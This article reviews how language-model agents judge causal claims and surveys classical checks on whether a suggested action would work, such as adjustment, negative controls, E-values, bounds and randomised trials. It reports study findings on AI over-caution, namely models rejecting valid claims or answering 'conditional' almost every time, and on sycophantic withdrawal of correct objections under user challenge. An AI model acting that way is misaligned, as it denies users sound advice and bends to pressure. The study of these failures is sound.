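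Dismissing a team requires more confidence than running a trial. Suppose the dismissal saves $400,000 if AI can do the team's work and loses $1,000,000 if it can't. The company should then be at least 71% confident that AI can do the work, since 0.71 × 400,000 is about the same as 0.29 × 1,000,000. The same weak evidence can therefore support a trial but not a dismissal. A study of advice should take the stakes into account, but Okumura's scoring treats both decisions alike.

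Advising a company to run a trial also requires some thought about causes. If the company changes its workflow during the trial and then compares writing times before and after, it will be as uncertain as the consulting firm was.

### Too much caution

Every scenario in Okumura's study called for caution. A model that objected to every causal claim would have scored perfectly, so the results can't show whether the request to reconsider also makes models reject claims that the evidence does support.

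*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 5,147 short cases that measures separately how often models reject valid causal claims and how often they accept invalid ones. In some cases, a sound design such as a randomised trial or a lottery supports the claim. In others, the claim rests on an error such as selection bias. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested models on 454 of these cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims at association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. It is older than the models Okumura tested, but the result shows that models can be too cautious. Other models instead accepted invalid claims.

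A model can also be too cautious by calling every question undecidable. Chang looked for this in claims about what would have happened in particular cases. GPT-5.2 correctly rejected 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional", meaning that the facts don't settle the matter, 92% of the time.

Chang also found that models often withdrew a correct objection when a user challenged it. A request to reconsider could have a similar effect by hinting that the first answer was wrong. Okumura did not test a neutral "please think about it again", but one could check for this effect by comparing it with Okumura's request on both valid and invalid claims.

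Geng and colleagues set a higher standard for caution than Okumura does. A "wise refusal" must identify the specific threat to the claim, include a request for the missing information that would settle it, and withhold agreement until that information arrives. For the consulting firm, a model might point to the change in workflow and ask whether consultants without the tool had also become faster. Okumura would give "There may be confounders" 2 points and count it as caution, but it doesn't identify anything the manager could find out.

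### When agents can experiment

An agent that can run experiments can gather more evidence instead of guessing or refusing. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, tested how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 do this. They simulated systems with four to seven variables and five to nine causal arrows between them. An agent first received 15 to 50 rows of ordinary observations. It could then set one variable at a time to a value of its choice and see 10 to 25 new rows. Finally, it submitted a diagram of what causes what.

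The agent could make as many interventions as an ideal experimenter would need to settle every direction that the observations leave open, plus up to two extra interventions, with no extras on the strictest levels. The test used the same 48 systems for every method, eight at each of six levels.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of submitted arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of true arrows that the agent found), so an agent can't do well by submitting very few arrows or very many. An arrow in the wrong direction counts as an error.

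The main comparison was with PC, a standard algorithm that predates language models. PC removes the link between two variables if they become independent when certain others are held fixed, then gives the remaining links whatever directions the pattern of independence implies. The researchers added a simple rule for experiments, which was to change the variable with the most undecided links and see which of its neighbours changed.

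| Method | F1 without interventions | F1 with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC, with the simple rule for interventions | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, raw data | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, statistical tools | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4, raw data | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4, statistical tools | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Random diagrams | 23.6% | 23.6% |

With experiments, PC's score tripled, while Claude's score on raw data fell slightly and GPT-5.4 did no better than random diagrams. About two thirds of the arrows PC submitted were correct, compared with about one third of Claude's. Claude found nearly as many true arrows as PC but also submitted many more false ones. This makes its advice dangerous, because the user can't tell which arrows to act on.

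The statistical tools, which computed correlations and tested independence, led both models to submit fewer arrows and intervene less. With these tools, interventions did improve the models' scores, so the models learned something from the experiments, but they still scored lower than with raw data.

The random score is high because the diagrams have so many arrows that guesses often hit a true one. The simulated systems also suit PC, since they are linear and have no hidden confounders. Even so, Claude beat PC on the two levels with the least data. Perhaps most importantly, the models could only read the numbers directly or use the few tools provided, while an agent that can write and run code could run PC itself. The results therefore show what GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could do with this set of tools, which is less than many agents have in everyday use.

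### Leaving the verdict to something else

One response to these weaknesses is to let a language model help with the work but leave the final causal judgment to something else. Okumura suggests having one agent write a proposal and another audit its causal claims, though the study didn't test this arrangement.

Chang tested a similar procedure, in which a separate judge checks whether a model's answer follows from its own reasoning. If the model writes that a claim suffers from confounding and then calls the claim valid, the judge sends the answer back. After the first failure, the model is also told to be highly sceptical and ignore the user's hints. With this procedure, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" less often. Newer models needed 1.8 retries per question on average. The judge isn't given the right answer, so it passes consistent reasoning from a false premise. Chang also warns that too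 sceptical an instruction makes models refuse too often, which is another reason to test Okumura's request on valid claims.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, take the choice of causal diagram away from the model. Their method, A-CBO, works like this:

1. The model proposes several diagrams, which start out equally probable.
2. A program finds the yes-or-no question that best separates them, such as whether C would change if someone changed A.
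3. The model answers three times, and the program takes the majority answer.
4. The program multiplies the weight of each diagram by 0.9 if it predicted that answer and by 0.1 if it didn't, then returns to step 2.

With two candidate diagrams, three answers favouring the same one give it odds of 729 to 1. On Corr2Cause, a benchmark that lists correlations in words and asks whether a causal claim follows, five models had F1 scores of 27% to 34% without the method and 73% to 93% with it. The strongest was GLM-5.1, and the weakest was the much older LLaMA-7B.

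These are large gains, but the "interventions" in A-CBO are only questions to the same language model. Nobody changes one variable to see what happens to another. Roy and Parbhoo give the example of two diagrams, A → B → C and A ← B → C. Both imply the same correlations and independences, so the description of the data doesn't reveal whether changing A would change C. The model can only guess, and if it repeats the guess in answer to related questions, the program will rate it almost certain without any new evidence. A manager with such data should be told that the data don't settle the question.

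Roy and Parbhoo also report that A-CBO beats trained models by a wide margin on a new benchmark with up to 24 variables. But the correct answer to every question in that benchmark is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%, compared with 83% for A-CBO with GLM-5.1.

*AgentCBO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model's suggestions with simulated experiments. The model, Qwen3.5-35B, generates suggestions about which variables influence which, and the PC algorithm checks the data. Together they produce a diagram with a protected core and some uncertain links. Later changes may affect only the uncertain links, and only if the new diagram scores better on statistical tests. A fixed rule then determines whether to adopt the diagram. An optimiser uses the adopted diagram to choose which variables to change, tries the change and records the result.

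On ten simulated problems with a budget of 50 steps, the method did about as well as an optimiser that was given the true diagram. It beat an otherwise identical version without a language model on eight problems, tied on one and did slightly worse on one, though many of the gains were small. In a separate test with a deliberately bad diagram, the fixed rule prevented any harm. Switching the rule off led to worse results in all ten runs.

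An error by the language model does limited damage in this design. It may waste some experiments, but the optimiser's final recommendation is an action it has already tried.

Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that a language model should not contribute to the diagram at all, because once its output enters the calculation, nobody can tell whether an arrow reflects the data or something the model read. In their platform, causal-learn+, agents inspect data, explain the assumptions of different methods and help interpret results. Established algorithms draw the diagram, and the user must approve any outside knowledge that goes into it.

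This objection also applies to AgentCBO, but less strongly, because its experiments can expose a wrong arrow in the diagram. When a company has only past records, no later step corrects the mistake, so the stricter rule makes more sense. An agent that recommends a method or suggests dropping a variable can still influence the diagram, though, and a user without training may approve whatever it suggests. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the platform with a personality questionnaire that nearly 20,000 people completed, but they don't measure whether using the platform leads to better conclusions.

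### Letting an agent learn about causes

*CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) does the opposite and lets the agent build up its own causal knowledge. CauProphet stores proposed causes with the conditions under which they hold and the evidence for and against them. When a new task arrives, it retrieves what seems relevant, compares it with the current facts and writes a working explanation. Afterwards, it revises what it has stored.

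For links in its causal diagram, it keeps a running score:

log-odds = starting value + supporting evidence − contrary evidence.

A piece of evidence counts for 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on the model's confidence in it. A link that starts at 0.25 and gains one piece of medium-strength support reaches 1.25, or a probability of 78%. If strong contrary evidence then subtracts 2, the probability falls to 32% and the agent stops using the link. The arithmetic is sound if the pieces of evidence are independent, but the language model decides what counts as support and how strong it is. If the model mistook a correlation for an effect, it would store the mistaken link with a fairly high score.

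Wu and Lu's main result is that CauProphet, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ranked stocks by their next-day returns 25.4% better than an agent that kept ordinary text notes, the weakest of the three alternatives. The improvement over a plain agent without notes was about 16%. Each study ran only once. Ranking stocks is a prediction problem, like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, so success doesn't require knowing what causes the returns. In another test, on 24 questions about world events, CauProphet's top answer was right 28.6% of the time before the events were settled, compared with 21.3% for the plain agent, but the two were equal on the final day.

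A simulated drone game is a better test of causal knowledge, because the agent has to experiment and then choose a design. CauProphet won all three attempts in each of two scenarios that contained a misleading pattern, while the plain agent won once in one scenario and never in the other. Some of this difference could be luck, because there were so few attempts. CauProphet won none in a third scenario, which had noisy weather.

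Wu and Lu also show CauProphet giving advice with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In October 2026, a user supplied data from a classroom experiment and asked whether AI helps students learn mathematics. Students whose AI tutor could give full answers had scored 13.7 points higher in practice than students without AI, but 5.4 points lower in a later exam where AI was not allowed. Students whose tutor gave hints had scored 36.1 points higher in practice and about the same in the exam as students without AI. The agent concluded that better practice scores did not mean that students had learned more. It also correctly avoided adjusting the exam results for practice scores, because the tutors had already affected those scores. The data came from a published study whose main analysis the agent followed, so the task was easier than working out a sound comparison without that guide.

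In the other case, a shopper with a budget of 200 yuan wanted a particular Labubu figure within three weeks. Resale prices were falling, and the shopper wondered whether to wait. CauProphet pointed out that prices can fall because of weaker demand or greater supply. It recommended buying at about 160 yuan or less, and otherwise waiting seven to ten days before deciding. This advice was reasonable under either explanation, since the shopper risked little by following it. But the agent also proposed that buyers were opening sealed boxes to look for rare figures and reselling the ordinary ones. It saved this explanation for future use without testing it, although the news reports it found supported the explanation only indirectly.

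## How can one check that a suggested action would work?

The table lists six ways a manager or an AI agent can check whether a suggested action would work, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. A rollout or a trial requires someone to act, but the others need only existing records.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagram with adjustment | Confounding by recorded variables | Confounding by anything missing from the records |
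| Negative controls | Hidden biases that the control shares | Hidden biases that it doesn't share |
| Sensitivity analysis | A weak hidden confounder as the whole explanation | A strong hidden confounder |
| Bounds | Effects outside a certain range, whatever the confounders | Any effect inside the range, often including zero |
| Staged rollout | Trends that affect all sites equally | Other differences between sites, unless the order is random |
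| Randomised trial | Confounding, apart from chance differences | Different effects in other places or at other times |

### Adjusting for recorded confounders

The factory's engineers repaired every machine that rattled and no others. In a causal diagram of the factory, the fault is the only confounder. An analyst with a record of which machines had the fault would compare repaired and unrepaired machines among the faulty ones, do the same among the healthy ones, and then average the results over all machines.

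The engineers' strict rule made such comparisons impossible. If they had instead repaired a random 80% of the faulty machines and 20% of the healthy ones, repaired machines would still have survived less often than the others (67.4% against 82%). But adjusting for the fault would give the correct survival rates of 78.5% if all machines are repaired and 62.5% if none are.

According to American guidance in *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions*, adjustment works only if the analyst knows all the confounders and has measured them properly. Adjustment can even make hidden confounding worse. In simulations in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*, making two groups more alike in their recorded features made them less alike in unrecorded ones. Asking a language model to reconsider its answer may reveal a forgotten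 confounder, but it doesn't add data on that confounder to the records.

### Testing for effects that can't exist

An analyst can look for hidden confounding by repeating the analysis with an outcome that the action can't influence. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them* that this outcome, called a negative control, must be open to the same biases as the real one. At the factory, the analyst could count how often each machine stopped in the month before the engineers' visit. The repairs can't have affected those stops, so if the repaired machines had stopped more often than the others, they were probably in worse condition to begin with. This control would miss faults that had only just developed.

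*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the use of controls in RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tries to reproduce drug trial results from insurance records. The researchers knew roughly what to expect for 35 control outcomes, and 83% came out as expected. In one exception, patients on one anti-clotting drug had a 17% lower rate of hospital admission for pneumonia than patients on another, although neither drug should affect pneumonia. The estimate for the main outcome still agreed with the trial, as it did in five of the six cases with an unexpected control result.

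The reverse also happened in a study of a new diabetes drug. The control came out as expected, but the records suggested 19% fewer cardiovascular events, whereas the trial had found no difference. Wang and Schneeweiss suspect that patients on the expensive new drug were better off than those on the cheap older drug used for comparison.

In *Negative controls*, Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) argue that the method can miss confounding and can also raise false alarms. A reassuring result may also come from having too few cases or from two biases cancelling out. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of those papers explained why the control should share the biases of the real outcome.

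### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

A sensitivity analysis measures how easily hidden confounding could overturn a conclusion, which has nothing to do with a model's sensitivity to its inputs. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, is a simple version. It starts from the risk ratio RR, the risk with the action divided by the risk without it:

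E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If RR is below 1, one uses 1/RR instead. For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2 = 3.41. After adjustment for the recorded confounders, a hidden confounder could explain the whole association if it were 3.41 times as common among people who took the action and multiplied the risk by 3.41. If one of these links is weaker, the other has to be stronger.

The formula comes from a limit on how far a confounder can distort a risk ratio. If it is *a* times as common in one group and multiplies the risk by *b*, it can change the ratio by a factor of at most

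ab/(a + b − 1).

When *a* and *b* are both 3.41, this factor is 2. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. If the interval runs from 1.2 to 3.3, that E-value is 1.69, so a much weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

The repair log gives a high E-value that could be mistaken for strong evidence that repairs cause breakdowns. 40% of repaired machines broke down, compared with 5% of the others, which gives a risk ratio of 8 and an E-value of 15.5. But every repaired machine was faulty and none of the others were, so *a* is infinite and *b* needs to be only 8 to explain this ratio. Among unrepaired machines, a fault multiplies the risk of a breakdown by 14 (70% against 5%), which is enough to reverse the result.

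The main criticism of E-values is that researchers can present almost any value as reassuring, because the number contains no information about which confounders exist. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers (16%) concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings. Nobody knows how many should have, but 16% seems low for research without randomisation. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming the likely confounders and comparing the E-value with the strength of measured ones. At the factory, that would have meant asking the engineers why they chose those machines, and they would have mentioned the rattle.

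### Bounds on the repair log

One can bound an action's effect without guessing how strong a confounder is. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) introduced this method, which fills in every unobserved outcome, first with the worst possible value and then with the best.

The engineers repaired half of the machines, and 60% of those survived. If they had repaired the other half too, anywhere from none to all of that half might have survived. Of the machines they left alone, 95% survived, but the survival rate of the repaired half without repairs could likewise have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

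| Policy | Lowest possible survival | Highest possible survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair all | ½ × 60% + ½ × 0% = 30% | ½ × 60% + ½ × 100% = 80% | 78.5% |
| Repair none | ½ × 0% + ½ × 95% = 47.5% | ½ × 100% + ½ × 95% = 97.5% | 62.5% |

The ranges overlap, so the log alone can't show which policy is better. Repairing everything instead of nothing could lower survival by as much as 67.5 points or raise it by as much as 32.5. A longer log wouldn't narrow this range, because half of the outcomes under each policy would still be missing.

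Under the engineers' own rule, 77.5% of the machines survived. The bounds imply that repairing every machine could raise this by at most 2.5 percentage points, whatever the confounders were, so a consultant who promised a 10-point improvement would be wrong.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If a repair never causes a breakdown, the survival rate is between 77.5% and 80% when all machines are repaired and between 47.5% and 77.5% when none are. Repairing everything is then at least as good as repairing nothing. But mechanics sometimes damage machines, so someone who knows the machines has to defend the assumption. Yoo's *Partial Identification* cites Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", under which stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

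### How often do adjusted estimates match experiments?

Facebook lets advertisers run experiments in which a random control group never sees an ad. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 of these experiments to test whether adjustment could have replaced them. They set the control groups aside and compared people who had seen the ad with people in the same target audience who hadn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 features. Their methods included double machine learning and matching people with a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad.

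The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage by which an ad increased an outcome among the people who saw it.

| Type of outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

About four times out of five, double machine learning came closer to the experimental estimate than a raw comparison did. But its estimate still differed significantly from the experimental one about three quarters of the time. An advertiser who relied on it could easily pay for ads that lose money.

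Facebook's system decides who sees an ad partly by predicting who will respond. Those predictions use data from the moment of each auction, which the system typically doesn't store. Gordon and colleagues consider this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem", because a better algorithm would not recover the missing data.

RCT-DUPLICATE is more encouraging. Wang and Schneeweiss took 32 drug trials and searched three American insurance databases for patients who would have qualified. They matched patients starting one drug with similar patients starting another, using more than 100 characteristics, and registered each plan before analysing the results. The correlation between the database estimates and the trial results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records allowed them to imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16.

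Two differences between the projects probably explain much of the contrast. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials whose outcomes and main confounders were in the records, while Facebook's records lacked much of what determined who saw an ad. Most of the drug trials also compared two active drugs, and patients who start different drugs for the same disease tend to be fairly similar. When the comparison was between an expensive drug and a cheap one, estimates from the records were misleading too.

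The drug results are also less certain than the correlation suggests. Wang and Schneeweiss defined close imitation after seeing where the difficulties lay, and removing one or two unusual trials could move the overall correlation anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. A correlation can also be high when every estimate is too large, as long as the estimates rise and fall with the trial results.

Some disagreements arise because the studies measure a treatment's effect under different conditions, not because of confounding. In one trial, a treatment for chronic lung disease lowered the rate of the main outcome by 15%, but the database study found a 13% increase. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual maintenance drugs when it began, which few patients do in ordinary care. A doctor would need to know which study's conditions applied to the patient.

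*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 such comparisons from 49 studies, including most of those in RCT-DUPLICATE. In the table, "agreement" means that the difference between the two results was small enough to be due to chance.

| Comparisons | Number | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Schneeweiss, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
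| Wang and Schneeweiss, close imitations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| Wang and colleagues, close imitations | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

Imprecise estimates can more easily agree in this sense. By a stricter measure, 59% of the 106 database estimates were within 20% of the trial's. Wang and colleagues also left out lifestyle, financial and educational interventions, partly because these are hard to measure in ordinary records, so their figures provide little evidence about advice to lose weight, pay off a loan or study more.

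All 106 pairs involved trials with published results, so researchers could have known what answer to aim for. Forecasting a trial that hasn't finished is a fairer test. In *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), Wang and Schneeweiss presented forecasts for seven ongoing trials, six of which had reported results by then. Four of the six forecasts fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. The most impressive was for oral semaglutide, a diabetes drug. In the raw records, it appeared to cut major cardiovascular events by 46%. Adjustment reduced this estimate to 15%, and the trial found 14%. Another of the four was less informative because the trial had ended early and its confidence interval ran from a 41% reduction to almost a threefold increase.

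Wang and Schneeweiss propose using trials to calibrate database studies. An analyst first uses the database to reproduce a finished trial, such as one of a blood thinner after hip replacement. If the results match well enough, the analyst applies the same method to a related question, such as the drug's effect after knee replacement, and checks whether the conclusion would still hold if the error were as large as in the first comparison. A company could do the same with one experiment and its own records. The method assumes that the error would be similar in both cases, and nobody can test that without a second trial.

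### Staged rollouts and randomised trials

In a staged rollout, an organisation introduces a change at a few sites before the rest. Suppose one hall of the factory starts repairing all its machines, and survival there rises from 60% to 80%. Over the same period, survival in a hall that changed nothing rises from 65% to 69%, perhaps because of cooler weather. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of 16 points. This assumes that both halls would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the manager chose the first hall because it had just had a terrible month, that hall would probably have improved more than the other even without the repairs.

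Drawing lots for the order of the halls removes this problem and turns the rollout into a randomised trial, but one that needs enough halls. The simplest trial randomises individual machines. The number needed in each arm is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the survival rates under the two policies. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if repairs have no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With 78.5% and 62.5%, the answer is about 124 machines per arm.

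Smaller effects require much larger trials to detect. Detecting a gain of 8 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%, would take about 540 machines per arm. Randomising whole halls also raises the number of machines needed, because machines in the same hall share a crew and a power supply. With 20 machines per hall and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, each arm would need about 1.95 times as many machines, or 13 halls.

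Knowing the confounder lets the engineers run a smaller trial with fewer breakdowns. If they randomised only rattling machines, where a repair raises survival from 30% to 60%, they would need 40 per arm and should expect 12 extra breakdowns from withholding repairs. The trial with 124 per arm would leave about 62 faulty machines unrepaired, leading to about 19 extra breakdowns.

A trial measures an average effect under its own conditions. A job programme that helps 100 people may help each participant less if 10,000 take part and compete for the same vacancies. Similarly, the factory's result may not apply to newer machines.

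### What to monitor after deployment

Predictive accuracy is a poor measure of an agent's decisions, as with self-fulfilling predictions in medicine. After retraining, the agent that learned from the repair log would correctly predict 62.5% survival and still repair nothing.

The factory should instead compare survival under different actions, and make a few decisions at random to keep the comparison fair. It could repair 5% of the machines by lottery, whatever the agent recommends. After about 1,110 machines, 56 of them repaired, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the 16-point difference. If the chance of a random repair varies by kind of machine, the factory has to record those chances and weight the results accordingly.

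The records should include both the recommendation and the action actually taken, since staff may overrule the agent. The comparison must also use the target itself. For example, a lender should compare repayment rather than credit scores among people who received different advice, because a rise in scores could come from gaming. When the target takes years to appear, as with heart attacks, monitoring can't give an early warning unless trials have shown that a faster measure responds in the same way.

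### When a trial is impossible or wrong

Trials may be unethical, impractical or too expensive. Researchers could not randomly assign people to take up smoking, or send patients with pneumonia and asthma home to measure how many die. But confidence that an action works does not justify skipping a trial. Doctors were confident about the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats until a trial showed that the drugs were killing people.

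Researchers can often find an acceptable way to randomise. When a programme has more applicants than places, a lottery is a fair way to choose and also creates a control group. Researchers can offer randomly chosen smokers help with quitting and leave the decision to them. A hospital can randomise only patients for whom its doctors don't know which treatment is better.

If randomisation isn't possible, a fixed threshold may help. When a bank lends to everyone with a score of at least 600, applicants with 599 and 601 are nearly alike, so a jump in a later outcome at 600 is probably an effect of the loan. The result applies only near the threshold, and the method fails if applicants can push their scores just over it. Several studies with different weaknesses are more convincing than one, provided they don't share a bias.

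Sometimes the bounds are enough to decide without a trial. The machines that the engineers left alone already survived 95% of the time, so repairing them could prevent at most 5 breakdowns per 100. If a breakdown costs $10,000, each repair saves at most $500 on average. A factory that pays $600 per repair can therefore keep leaving those machines alone. A trial would have needed about 1,500 healthy machines per arm to detect the true gain of 2 percentage points.

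### How much proof does an action need?

An action that gains G if it works and loses L if it fails is worth taking when the probability that it works is above

L / (G + L).

This is why dismissing a team, in the earlier example, required so much more confidence than trying out a tool. The formula also shows why it matters whether one can undo the action. Suppose a new maintenance schedule would save the factory $10,000 a month for two years if it works, and cost $30,000 a month if it doesn't.

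| When the factory can stop a failing schedule | Loss if it fails | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $720,000 | 75% |
| After six months | $180,000 | 43% |
| After one month | $30,000 | 11% |

The lower figures apply only if the factory would notice the failure by then, so even a reversible action needs strong evidence if nobody is monitoring it. Some of the damage may also remain after the action stops. A company can withdraw an offer that drives customers away, but many of those who left won't come back.

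For cheap and reversible actions, such as reminder texts, a plausible correlation is enough to justify an experiment, and its results can be used to decide whether to continue. An irreversible action that could do serious harm should normally wait for a randomised trial, or for several independent kinds of evidence if a trial is impossible. Waiting can also do serious harm, for example to a patient who will die without treatment.

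The calculation should include everyone's losses. If a lender advises a rejected applicant to move to another city for a better-paid job and the next application fails, the lender loses almost nothing. The applicant has paid for the move and may have given up a home, so the lender needs much stronger evidence for the advice than it would if only its own losses counted.
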